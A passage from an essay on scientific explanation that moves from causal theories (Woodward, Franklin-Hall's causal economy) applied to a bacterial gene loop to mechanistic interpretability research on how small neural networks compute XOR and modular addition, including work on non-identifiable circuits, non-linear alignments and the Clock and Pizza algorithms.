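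She also considers balancing coverage against stability (the range of background conditions in which a causal relation holds) and concludes that this fails too. She argues against each proposed standard by finding a variable that meets it but that no scientist would use. She calls the difficulty the variables problem and thinks every causal theory of explanation faces some version of it.

Woodward proposes, among other limits on variables, that it should be possible to set each variable in an explanation independently of the others. This rule is useful for the loop because the formula for T contains both *a* and Y. If we halve the time it takes the cell to lose half its Y but hold the steady level fixed, the delay falls from 19 minutes to about 10. But if production stays the same, losing Y faster also lowers its steady level, and the delay rises to 22 minutes. Someone who treats *a* and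 Y as separate causes will therefore expect the wrong result. Replacing Y with b/a solves the problem, since production and loss can change separately. But the rule only concerns how to choose variables at one level of detail. It doesn't rule out describing the loop in terms of atoms, since an experimenter could in principle move those one at a time too.

In 2021 Woodward answered Franklin-Hall with an idea he calls conditional irrelevance, which is better suited to the stop problem. An explanation can leave out a detail if changing it would make no difference to the outcome while the variables the explanation uses are held fixed. The shape of AraC affects the delay, but only through K, *a* and *b*. If these are fixed, we could replace AraC with a protein of a completely different shape and Z would start at the same time. By this criterion the explanation should stop at the equations, even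 though the shape of AraC is a cause of the delay.

This seems to be the best available reason for leaving the shape out, and it doesn't appeal to the limits of human minds. But it shows only where we may stop adding detail. Suppose someone explains that Z started after 20 minutes because the slow route takes 20 minutes. Once we fix that duration, K, *a* and *b* make no further difference, so we may stop there too. To prefer the equations, we have to add that a good explanation shows what would change the delay. Conditional irrelevance also can't show that Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons are the wrong parts. Once we fix that the last quarter releases neurotransmitter when the third one excites it, the channels inside the quarters make no further difference either.

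### Causal economy

Franklin-Hall's own proposal is that the best explanation has the highest ratio of "delivery" to "cost". An explanation has a higher cost when it rules out more ways the world might have been. It has a higher delivery when it does more to make the event stable, meaning that the event would still have happened if many other things had been different. For example, if someone places a ball on the inside of a bowl's rim, it ends up at the bottom. Citing its exact starting point adds a lot of cost and little delivery, because the ball would have reached the bottom from any point on the rim.

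To define delivery, she imagines a range of possible worlds that differ from ours by a number of small physical changes, all made after a certain time. The steps are as follows:

1. Let each world run according to the laws of physics, and count those in which the event occurs. This is the baseline stability.
2. Return to the same worlds, and wherever the causes cited in the explanation fail to occur, insert them by a "small miracle".
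3. Let the worlds run on, and count again. This is the construct stability.
4. Subtract the baseline from the construct stability. The difference is what the explanation delivers.

Suppose that the arabinose genes in some cell switch on at 12:20, and that they do so in 300 of 1,000 nearby worlds. If we insert the fact that cAMP was high from noon onwards, they do so in 900, so this explanation delivers 600. If we also insert the exact position of every AraC molecule, the figure might rise to 950, a delivery of 650. But if the first explanation costs 10 units and the second 1,000, their ratios of delivery to cost are 60 and 0.65. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the account answers the stop problem. Franklin-Hall can grant that lower-level explanations deliver more and still deny that they are better, because they deliver less relative to their cost.

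She thinks the same ratio deals with the carving problem. Suppose we explain a neuron's release of neurotransmitter by the earlier state of its cell body. To say in physical terms that the cell body was firing, we would have to describe many ion channels and the ions on both sides of the membrane. Saying that the neuron encountered a high concentration of neurotransmitter has a lower cost. This example fits awkwardly with her definition, which makes cost depend on how many possibilities a description rules out, not on how long it is. If the cell body fires in nearly the same worlds in which neurotransmitter reaches the neuron, the two descriptions rule out nearly the same possibilities and should have about the same cost.

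The account also excludes background conditions. Oxygen is necessary for a forest fire, but it is already present in almost every nearby possible world, so inserting it changes nothing. In *Explaining Causal Selection with Explanatory Causal Economy*, Franklin-Hall presents this as a principled answer to why we call some necessary factors causes and others mere conditions. Most philosophers since John Stuart Mill had held that this depends on our practical interests.

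This result is a problem for the loop, however. The wiring is part of the cell's DNA, and a few small changes made shortly before noon will almost never alter it. It is therefore present in nearly every nearby world, like oxygen, and citing it delivers almost nothing. When we ask why the genes switched on at 12:20, causal economy implies that we should cite the arrival of cAMP at noon and treat the loop as background, but biologists cite the loop to explain the delay.

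Franklin-Hall partly answers this by treating an explanation with several black boxes as a collection of smaller explanations, each of which may include a principle linking an input to an output. One could explain separately how cAMP activates CRP, how active CRP raises AraC, and how both proteins start Z. To decide between this and a single box that leads from cAMP to Z, we ask whether the extra detail makes the event stable enough to justify including it. But the more reliable the loop is, the less we gain from the extra detail, so we would leave out a very reliable loop because of its reliability, which would be a strange reason to omit it.

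The difficulty may arise because she developed the account for single events, whereas the cell produces the delay repeatedly. She says that extending the account to regularities is relatively straightforward but doesn't do so in the paper. She also leaves open how to weigh delivery against cost, and allows that the right weights may depend partly on human interests and abilities. Even so, she argues that it is a fact about the world that some descriptions deliver an unusual amount for their cost.

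Her account also leaves to convention when the possible worlds begin to differ from ours, and this choice matters more for the loop. She calls it "quite consequential", because nothing earlier can count as explanatory, and compares it to the way scientists limit how far back they look. If the differences begin a minute before noon, the wiring is background, but if they begin millions of years earlier, many of the worlds contain bacteria with other wiring, and inserting the loop delivers a great deal. Whether the loop helps explain why the genes came on at 12:20 would then depend on how far back we chose to look, although the loop works the same way in either case.

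## A small network that computes XOR: many descriptions pass the same tests

Some disagreements about how to describe neurons and bacteria could come from missing evidence, because biologists have had to infer much of what happens inside them. With an artificial neural network, researchers can read every part exactly, change any part and run it again. Yet Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that even tiny networks usually have many explanations that pass the field's tests perfectly. They call this a failure of identifiability, a term borrowed from statistics. An explanation is identifiable under a set of criteria if it is the only one that satisfies them.

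### Units, weights and activations

An artificial neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products to a constant called a bias, and applies a non-linear function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2020) traces these units to McCulloch and Pitts's 1943 model of the nerve cell, which could be described using propositional logic.

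The smallest useful example also comes from logic. XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. No single unit can compute it. Suppose a unit outputs 1 only when w₁A + w₂B + b exceeds a threshold t. To compute XOR, w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both exceed t, while b and w₁ + w₂ + b must not. Adding the first pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 2t, which contradicts the sum of the second pair, w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 2t.

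The solution is to put a layer of units between the inputs and the output. Two of these "hidden" units are enough:

h₁ = ReLU(A + B)

h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 0.5)

output = 3h₁ − 4h₂

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

These weights are only an illustration. Normally a computer finds the weights by training, which means starting with random ones and adjusting them until the network's outputs are close to the right answers.

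We can overwrite one of the numbers in the table and run the rest of the calculation. For instance, if we hold h₂ at 0 and count any output above 0.5 as 1, the network computes OR, which is 1 when at least one input is 1. Neuroscientists approximate this kind of intervention with lesions and drugs, but here it is exact and has no side effects.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use such observations and interventions to work out what algorithm a trained network has learned. They face the carving problem too, because seeing every unit doesn't tell them which units, or combinations of units, are components. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that dividing a network into individual units or whole layers doesn't carve it "at its joints", since a unit may respond to several unrelated things and share a job with other units. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*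 (2026) describes methods that divide up a network's weights instead. In toy models with known mechanisms, these methods can recover parts that don't line up with units or layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a choice of parts is a hypothesis, which researchers should test against descriptions at neighbouring levels.

### Two ways to find an algorithm

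Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies. The circuit-first strategy looks for a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that reproduces its behaviour, and then interprets what the units in it do. To test a circuit, researchers remove everything else and compare its answers with the full network's:

circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which circuit and network agree) / (all inputs)

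A circuit is perfect if its error is 0. To interpret a perfect circuit, Méloux and colleagues choose a cutoff for each unit, count activations above the cutoff as 1 and those below as 0, and see which logic gate the unit matches. An interpretation is consistent if each gate's value follows from the values of the gates that feed into it.

Two descriptions of the example network fit all four inputs. With a cutoff of 0.5, h₁ is OR, because it exceeds 0.5 whenever at least one input is 1. With a cutoff of 1.5, it is AND, because it exceeds 1.5 only when both inputs are 1. Similarly, h₂ is AND with a cutoff of 1 and OR with a cutoff of 0.25. XOR means "OR but not AND", so we can say that h₁ computes OR and h₂ computes AND, or the reverse.

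The algorithm-first strategy starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the network for places where its steps might occur. The match has to survive interventions, which makes it a causal alignment. One takes two inputs, a base and a source, and runs the network on the source to see what activation a unit has. One then runs the network on the base but overwrites the unit with that activation, and does the same with the corresponding step of the algorithm. The score is called interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

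IIA = (pairs of inputs for which network and algorithm give the same output) / (all pairs)

With four possible inputs there are 16 pairs. An IIA of 1 for every step is a perfect alignment.

This test separates the two interpretations, which shows that an intervention can rule out an interpretation that fits every observation. Suppose both inputs are 0 and we overwrite h₁ with 1, its value when one input is 1. The output becomes 3, which counts as 1. We should expect this if h₁ computes OR, because OR is now 1 and AND is still 0. If h₁ computes AND, the output should have stayed at 0, because the new value of h₁ is still below the cutoff of 1.5. Over all 16 pairs, the OR interpretation gives the right output every time, while the AND interpretation does so only six times. The results for h₂ are the same.

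### Counting the explanations

Interventions don't always identify a single algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tested this by training networks with two hidden layers to compute logic gates. Their main example computes XOR and has three units in each hidden layer. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 perfect ones, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They also tested the reverse approach, starting from algorithms and looking for matches in the network. They tried only two ways of computing XOR and found perfect alignments for both, in 159 different places altogether.

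Méloux and colleagues repeated the experiment with other random starting weights and other gates. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect alignment. The study also undercounted the possible interpretations. In the larger set of experiments, it skipped the densest circuits because there were too many to check, and it never considered interpretations that spread one gate over several units.

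They also varied the networks and the training:

| Change | Circuit-first explanations | Algorithm-first explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Five units in each hidden layer instead of two | Median rises from 38 to 910,000 | Median rises from 8 to 3,700 |
| Train one network on several gates at once | Fewer, up to four gates | Fewer, up to four gates |
| Add noise to the training inputs | Average number of circuits falls from 52.3 to 28.6, but interpretations rise from 107,000 to 285,000 | No significant change |
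| Train until the error is very small | No clear change | Slightly fewer algorithms |
| Show some inputs much more often than others | More circuits and more interpretations overall | No significant change |

Larger networks had far more explanations than smaller ones, although one might have expected a large network to compute the gate in a small part of itself and leave few alternatives. Networks trained on several gates had fewer explanations, presumably because they had less spare capacity for each gate. Training does not seem to be why there are several explanations, however, since Méloux and colleagues also found several in untrained networks whose random weights happened to compute a gate.

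Listing every circuit quickly becomes impossible as networks grow, but we can still look for counterexamples. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with hundreds of units to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s, and examined only its last few layers. These layers alone had 3,209 perfect circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if the earlier layers have even one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports different circuits for the same behaviour in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

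### Whether the explanations conflict

Having many explanations is a problem only if they disagree. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they share a goal and a method but name different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this definition, two explanations can be incompatible even when few people would say they disagree about how the network works. For one XOR network, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 algorithms and list the four that align perfectly. One is "at least one input is 1, and not both". Another is "it is not the case that both inputs are 1 or neither is". By De Morgan's law, a rule for moving "not" in and out of brackets, these are the same formula written differently. They also align with the same pairs of units, except that 0 and 1 are swapped.

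The circuits need not conflict either. A circuit error of 0 shows that a circuit can compute XOR without the rest of the network, and two circuits can both do this, just as either kidney can regulate the blood alone. They would conflict if each were supposed to be the only circuit that the intact network uses, but circuit error doesn't test this, because it doesn't measure anything inside the intact network.

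Other differences are harder to explain away. In the same XOR network, the step "at least one input is 1" aligns perfectly with either of two units in the first hidden layer. One of the network's circuits has 24 consistent interpretations. The first unit computes NAND (not both) in half of them and NOR (neither) in the other half, depending on where one puts the cutoff. The example with h₁ and h₂ suggests that interventions would eliminate some of these interpretations, and the algorithm-first strategy does yield far fewer explanations, though almost never just one.

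This resembles the carving problem in some respects, since Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons passed the mechanists' tests along with the ion channels, as rival circuits do here. But a neuron has both quarters and channels, and the two descriptions don't contradict each other, so the question was only which explains better. In the example network the descriptions conflict, because h₁ can't serve as both OR and AND. Biologists have faced incompatible descriptions too, for example when they had to choose between adaptor molecules and holes in RNA, but they could hope that new evidence would decide the matter. Méloux and colleagues had already run the accepted tests on every possible input to the XOR networks. They also couldn't look up the answer, as Jonas and Kording could with their chip, because nobody designed the algorithm that training produced.

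The results show that complete access to a network's parts, together with the field's usual tests, is not enough to determine which algorithm the network uses. They do not prove that there is no fact about which one it uses. The tests cover only interventions that give a unit an activation it would have on some real input, and other experiments might distinguish between explanations that pass these tests equally well.

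### Mappings that fit any algorithm

The number of explanations also depends on what counts as a part of the network. As *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) makes explicit, a network implements an algorithm only relative to an alignment between the algorithm's variables and the network's. The simplest alignments assign each of the algorithm's variables its own group of units, which is often too strict for trained networks because they tend to spread information over many units.

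Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs have the same relation (same or different). An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Earlier researchers had trained a network on this task and could not match these steps to separate groups of units. They succeeded after rotating the space of activations, in effect treating certain weighted combinations of units as the parts.

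A rotation is a linear mapping, but nothing in the definition of causal alignment requires mappings to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any reversible mapping is allowed within each layer. They proved that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

1. One could in principle list all the possible inputs.
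2. Each layer's activations differ for different inputs, so no information about the input is lost.
3. For every layer and every output, some set of activations in that layer produces that output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

The reason, roughly, is that if a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough mapping can compute from them the value that any step of the algorithm should have. When someone intervenes on that step, the mapping can supply activations that produce the output the algorithm requires, so the mapping performs the computation attributed to the network.

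Geiger and colleagues give an example of how this happens. Suppose a system for comparing pairs has one part that records whether the objects in the first pair match, and another that contains the final answer. No part records whether the objects in the second pair match, but we can calculate this from the other two values, because if the answer is "yes", the second pair match exactly when the first pair do. A mapping that does this calculation will make the system appear to contain the missing step.

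Sutter and colleagues also found such mappings in practice. They trained small networks on the task with two pairs and fitted mappings of increasing complexity. Linear mappings did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggested that the network had finished using the two comparisons by then. With complex mappings this pattern disappeared, and the algorithm aligned almost perfectly with every layer. Complex mappings even reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. On language models with random weights, they reached 100% for an algorithm that works out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. The theorem does not cover these untrained networks, because it assumes that a network can do the task.

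Franklin-Hall objected that Woodward's theory of explanation lets almost anything serve as a variable. Sutter and colleagues have in effect proved a version of her point. Interventions can distinguish algorithms only if something else limits which variables we may intervene on.

Their own experiments suggest one limit, since the mapping did badly on test sentences containing names that had not appeared in the sentences used to fit it. Geiger and colleagues build their reply on this kind of failure. They compare the theorem with older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. They accept that the network implements all these algorithms in a minimal sense, because each mapping lets us control the network as its algorithm predicts, but they deny that every one of them explains its behaviour well.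 We usually want to know what a system will do in cases we have not tried. If a child handles shapes and faces by checking each pair and comparing the results, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows. A mapping fitted only to shapes and faces gives us no reason to expect this.

This seems right about the mappings that Sutter and colleagues studied, and it gives a reason other than taste to prefer simple mappings. It helps less with the XOR networks, because XOR has only four inputs and the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted already succeed on all of them.

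### Doing without a unique explanation

One response is that we don't need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If an explanation predicts what a network will do and helps people control it, perhaps it doesn't matter that another would have done equally well. Some interpretability researchers have already argued this way. When critics objected that a popular method could misrepresent a network by activating normally dormant pathways, its defenders answered in part that its explanations were still useful for prediction and control.

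This works for purposes on which the surviving explanations agree. But two circuits that both predict a network's normal behaviour without error can predict different effects from damaging a unit that belongs to only one of them. That difference matters to someone who wants to edit or repair the network. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations do not give conflicting predictions in this way.

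Another response is to make the criteria stricter. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, preferring the circuit with the fewest parts did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They think it more promising to require a causal justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. This would count against a circuit that works in isolation but ignores units the intact network depends on.

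Hu and colleagues add that showing a part matters does not show what it does. They recommend working out where rival accounts make different predictions, then choosing an intervention that tests those predictions. In one of their examples, both sides of a mouse's brain are active during the delay before a planned movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Either side can therefore maintain the plan and restore the other, which recordings from undisturbed mice would not have revealed. Overwriting h₁ distinguished OR from AND in much the same way. But nobody has shown that such criteria would leave only one explanation of each XOR network, and Méloux and colleagues accept that a unique explanation may be unattainable.

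A third proposal, from Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), is to treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The two formulas related by De Morgan's law would then count as one explanation, as they should.

Sun and Toneva also propose a way to tell whether two networks share an interpretation without finding out what it is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour, and compare the activations. If the two networks share an interpretation, a variant of one should resemble the other about as closely as it resembles the network it was made from. To test the method, they wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for repeats. They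 built 100 networks for each algorithm and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The four sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 as a group, while the average between the sorting algorithms and the two that look for repeats was 0.01.

The method can therefore detect real differences between algorithms, at least when researchers know the right answer in advance. But if a network perfectly fits two interpretations that are not equivalent, it belongs to both sets of implementations, and we still don't know which interpretation explains its behaviour. Making the variants also requires knowing which parts lie outside the circuit, and Méloux and colleagues found that this question rarely has a single answer. Finally, the definition of equivalence depends on which mappings are allowed. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that if every mapping counts, the theorem of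 Sutter and colleagues applies and almost any network implements almost any interpretation. All interpretations of a task would then have nearly the same implementations, and researchers could no longer use the definition to distinguish sorting from counting.

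## A network that learned modular addition: filling in an incomplete description

Modular addition has thousands of possible inputs, so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on the rest to see whether it has learned a rule or memorised a table. XOR has only four inputs, too few for this test. Since 2023 several groups have described how networks do modular addition, each revising the last. Their revisions show that a description can be improved by filling a gap in it, correcting a wrong step, or finding a level of detail at which networks that looked different count as alike.

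### Adding on a circle

Adding two numbers modulo p means adding them and keeping the remainder after dividing by p. If p is 7, then 4 + 5 = 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. People do this with clocks, where p is 12 and a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on this task with p = 113. A transformer is the type of network behind most language models. This one has an attention step, which combines information from different positions in the input, followed by a layer of ReLU units. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right.

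Nanda and colleagues report that it used the following algorithm, with several values of a whole number k, called a frequency:

1. Turn a into the angle 2πka/p, stored as a cosine and a sine, and do the same with b.
2. Add the angles by the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
3. Score each possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is largest when c is right.
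4. Add up the scores for all the frequencies and choose the c with the highest total.

Going once round the circle changes nothing, so the network never has to divide. With p = 7, a = 4, b = 5 and frequencies 1 and 2,

score(c) = cos(2π(9 − c)/7) + cos(4π(9 − c)/7)

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
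| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

Frequency 1 alone would pick the right answer, but the answers 1 and 3 would score fairly close to it. With p = 113, the right answer's neighbours would come much closer, scoring 0.998 against 1. The trained network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it weighted them equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

### Taking frequencies away

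The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and 433 of its 512 ReLU units closely followed an expression in sines and cosines of a single frequency. However, these results show only a good fit, and the Hodgkin-Huxley equations also fitted their data well.

Nanda and colleagues therefore removed the five key frequencies from the network, and its performance fell to chance. When they instead removed all the other frequencies, performance improved slightly. Accuracy was already close to 100%, but the loss, a measure of error that also depends on how strongly the network favours the right answer, fell by 70%. In a related test, they deleted only the ten directions in the ReLU layer's output that carry the sines and cosines of the key frequencies. The loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give.

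These results show that the key frequencies are necessary and nearly sufficient, and that the algorithm is an idealisation, since the network performs better without the parts the description omits. But the tests provide little evidence about how the network carries out the second step. The identities require multiplying one input by another, which a ReLU unit cannot do. Nanda and colleagues found the right products in the ReLU layer's output but did not explain how the layer produced them. Their description was still partly a sketch at that point, because it gave a formula where it needed to describe an activity.

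### The same answers by another route

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two transformers that both added perfectly modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had its attention fixed to weight every position equally. They concluded that the first used the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had described and that the second used a different one. They named the first algorithm the Clock and the second the Pizza.

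The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but then averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre whose direction depends only on the sum. To find which line it is on, the network needs absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily. The score for each frequency becomes

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

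The new first factor depends on how far apart a and b are. If they lie nearly opposite each other, their average is close to the centre, so it is hard to tell which line the average belongs to. In the example with p = 7, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 2.0 for both 4 + 5 and 6 + 3. The Pizza gives it 1.52 for 4 + 5 and 1.12 for 6 + 3.

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to test the two algorithms against each other. The scores varied with a − b in the network with fixed attention but not in the other network. When they isolated one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. They then trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention and found a fairly sharp boundary between the two algorithms.

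These findings showed that Nanda and colleagues' description covered fewer networks than one might have assumed, much as the central dogma doesn't cover retroviruses. They didn't show that the description was wrong about the network Nanda and colleagues had studied. Even together, the two algorithms left out many networks. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task arranged the numbers in clean circles. Others placed them along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left most of the analysis of these for later.

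### Opening the black box

The Pizza description had a gap in the same place. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the ReLU layer doubles the angle of the averaged point by running every input and looking at the output. This check establishes what the layer computes without explaining how, and Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) objected in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that it treats the layer as a lookup table.

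Their answer is that the layer approximates an integral. Let s be the angle for a + b and t the angle for a candidate answer c, both at the same frequency. Each unit has its own phase φ, an offset that determines which sums it responds to most strongly. Apart from a scaling factor, the unit's activation is ReLU(cos(s/2 + φ)), and it adds to the score of c in proportion to cos(t + 2φ). If there are many units and their phases are spread evenly round the circle, the sum of their contributions is close to

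∫ ReLU(cos(s/2 + φ)) cos(t + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(s − t)

with φ running from −π to π. The right-hand side is the score in the Clock algorithm, multiplied by a constant. Each unit supplies one thin rectangle of the area under a curve, and no unit has to multiply anything. What matters is the doubling of the phase between a unit's input and its output, which Yip and colleagues found in the trained weights.

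In their main network, the sum over units differed from the exact integral by 3–5%. To test how well they understood the layer, they also tried to guarantee its accuracy with less work than checking every input. Someone who understood nothing about the layer would have to check them all, so a guarantee that takes less work reflects some understanding. From the weights alone, they proved that the error was at most 48–70%, depending on the frequency. This is better than no guarantee, but it is more than ten times the true error, and they acknowledge that they don't fully understand why the approximation is so good. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, every unit had the same main frequency in its input as in its output. The errors were below 10% in 82% of the cases they examined in those 100 networks.

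Yip and colleagues also found a mistake in the Pizza description. The Clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in the overall scores of their supposed Pizza network, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. The Clock formula fitted better because most units also respond weakly to twice their main frequency. This second response adds most to the right answer when a and b lie nearly opposite each other, which is where the Pizza algorithm is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the extra circles but thought they did not significantly affect the network's final answers. A network's scores alone are therefore a poor guide to the procedure that produced them.

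This work fills the gap for networks with fixed attention. Nanda and colleagues studied a network with ordinary attention, so the work fills the gap in their description only if the two kinds of network operate in the same way.

### When two networks count as alike

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that they do, at a sufficiently abstract level. Each frequency narrows down the candidates. In the table for 4 + 5, frequency 1 gives positive scores only to 1, 2 and 3, and frequency 2 only to 2, 5 and 6, so the answer, 2, is the only number that gets a positive score from both.

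The idea resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result in number theory. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The theorem requires a modulus with suitable factors, and a prime such as 113 has none. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate versions of these remainder classes, grouping numbers that lie close together when one counts round the circle in steps of a certain size. They regard the Clock and the Pizza as two implementations of this "approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem", as two programs can carry out the same search with different data structures.

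They tested the proposal on networks with one to four layers. Single sine waves fitted the first-layer units well, and the networks generally stayed accurate when the fitted waves replaced the units. With a modulus of 66, which does have factors, the networks tended to use frequencies that divide the numbers into exact classes. The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs to separate right answers clearly from wrong ones grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in the trained networks grew at about that rate.

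The abstract description therefore explains why a handful of frequencies is enough even for a large modulus, which the earlier descriptions did not. It also covers more networks, but it explains less about each one. For example, it doesn't imply that a network will favour the right answer more strongly for 4 + 5 than for 6 + 3, whereas the Pizza formula does.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the Clock algorithm, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not arise naturally. They downloaded the two kinds of network that Zhong and colleagues had trained and examined what enters the ReLU units. If a network has already added the angles, every pair with the same sum should land on the same point of a circle. If it has averaged the points, the pairs should fill a disc. Both networks produced a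 disc, including the one that was supposed to be a Clock. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, those with ordinary attention and those with fixed attention were almost indistinguishable in this respect. Networks that received the two numbers side by side produced a torus (the surface of a doughnut), and the disc is a projection of it.

If this is right, the Clock description contained a wrong step, and the integral probably explains what the ReLU layer does in both kinds of network. But the original evidence for a difference remains, because two networks can supply the same shape to their ReLU units and still use attention differently. Zhong and colleagues had compared how the scores respond to small changes in the first number and in the second. The responses matched almost perfectly in the Pizza network (99%) but not in the Clock network (33%).

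Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, also note that whether networks seem to converge on similar internal states depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Sun and Toneva applied their test for a shared interpretation to language models that had to work out who receives a drink in a sentence about John and Mary. Similarity was high within two families of models, GPT-2 and Pythia (0.73 and 0.92), but only 0.13 between them, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. Nobody seems to have used this test on the Clock and the Pizza.

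In the most recent work, *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) kept the task the same and varied the learning rule, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. Every rule that led to a general solution produced the same algorithm based on sines and cosines, but the size of the circuit varied. With a standard rule, the computation was concentrated in the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 units in a layer. When they made the learning signal equally strong for every unit, the number rose to about 254. They call the algorithm the same because the networks share the periodic computation, which they checked through the frequencies used and the form of the scores. They treat the alternative that Zhong and colleagues reported as a separate algorithm, which they say their networks did not use. Researchers therefore still disagree about whether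 there are one or two algorithms.

Some of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. The concentrated and spread-out circuits are alike if we ask why a network answers 2 to 4 + 5, but they differ if we ask what happens when the network is damaged or retrained. Sager and colleagues found that spread-out circuits withstood random deletion of units better, while concentrated ones learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by recruiting units they had barely used. The claim that two networks have the same mechanism is therefore incomplete until we say what the mechanism is supposed to explain. Once we have, whether the claim is true is a matter of fact, as it is with a mechanism's boundaries.

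The same holds for one network that performs several tasks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses Feucht and colleagues' finding that the language model Llama-3.1-8B reuses its compact circuit for ordinary addition to work out which month is six months after August. Researchers had expected it to use its separate representations for things like months. Because the model reuses the addition circuit, a description of that circuit gives some reason to expect correct answers to addition problems in untested forms, as long as the model uses the circuit for them too.

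### How the network works and how it came to work that way

None of these descriptions explains why training produces angles and frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that the fact that sines and cosines can represent modular addition doesn't imply that training must find them.

Nanda and colleagues had begun with a question about training. Their network showed "grokking": it got all its training examples right early on, failed on other pairs for a long time, and then improved abruptly. To find out what happened in between, they took saved copies of the network from during training and measured how well each one did with only the five key frequencies, and how well it did without them. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it built the circuit for adding angles, while its performance on new pairs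 hardly changed. That performance jumped only after this, when the network lost the memorised solution. The cause seems to be weight decay, a standard part of training that continually shrinks the weights and so favours solutions with smaller weights.

A gradual process therefore explains the sudden jump. But nobody could have taken these measurements without knowing which frequencies the finished network would use, so explaining the training depended on first explaining how the finished network works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes this as the usual method, in which researchers analyse the finished mechanism and then look for it in earlier versions.

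He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, treat the network's operation and its training as separate problems. They explain the operation by showing that the units for each frequency have evenly spread phases, so the errors of single units cancel out, as in a majority vote. They explain the training by analysing how each unit, which starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies, comes to have only one. The frequency that is strongest at the start and has the best-aligned phases grows exponentially faster than the others and comes to dominate. They prove this mainly for a simplified type of unit. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) derives a related result for longer sequences, where networks acquire the frequencies in order of their importance to the task.

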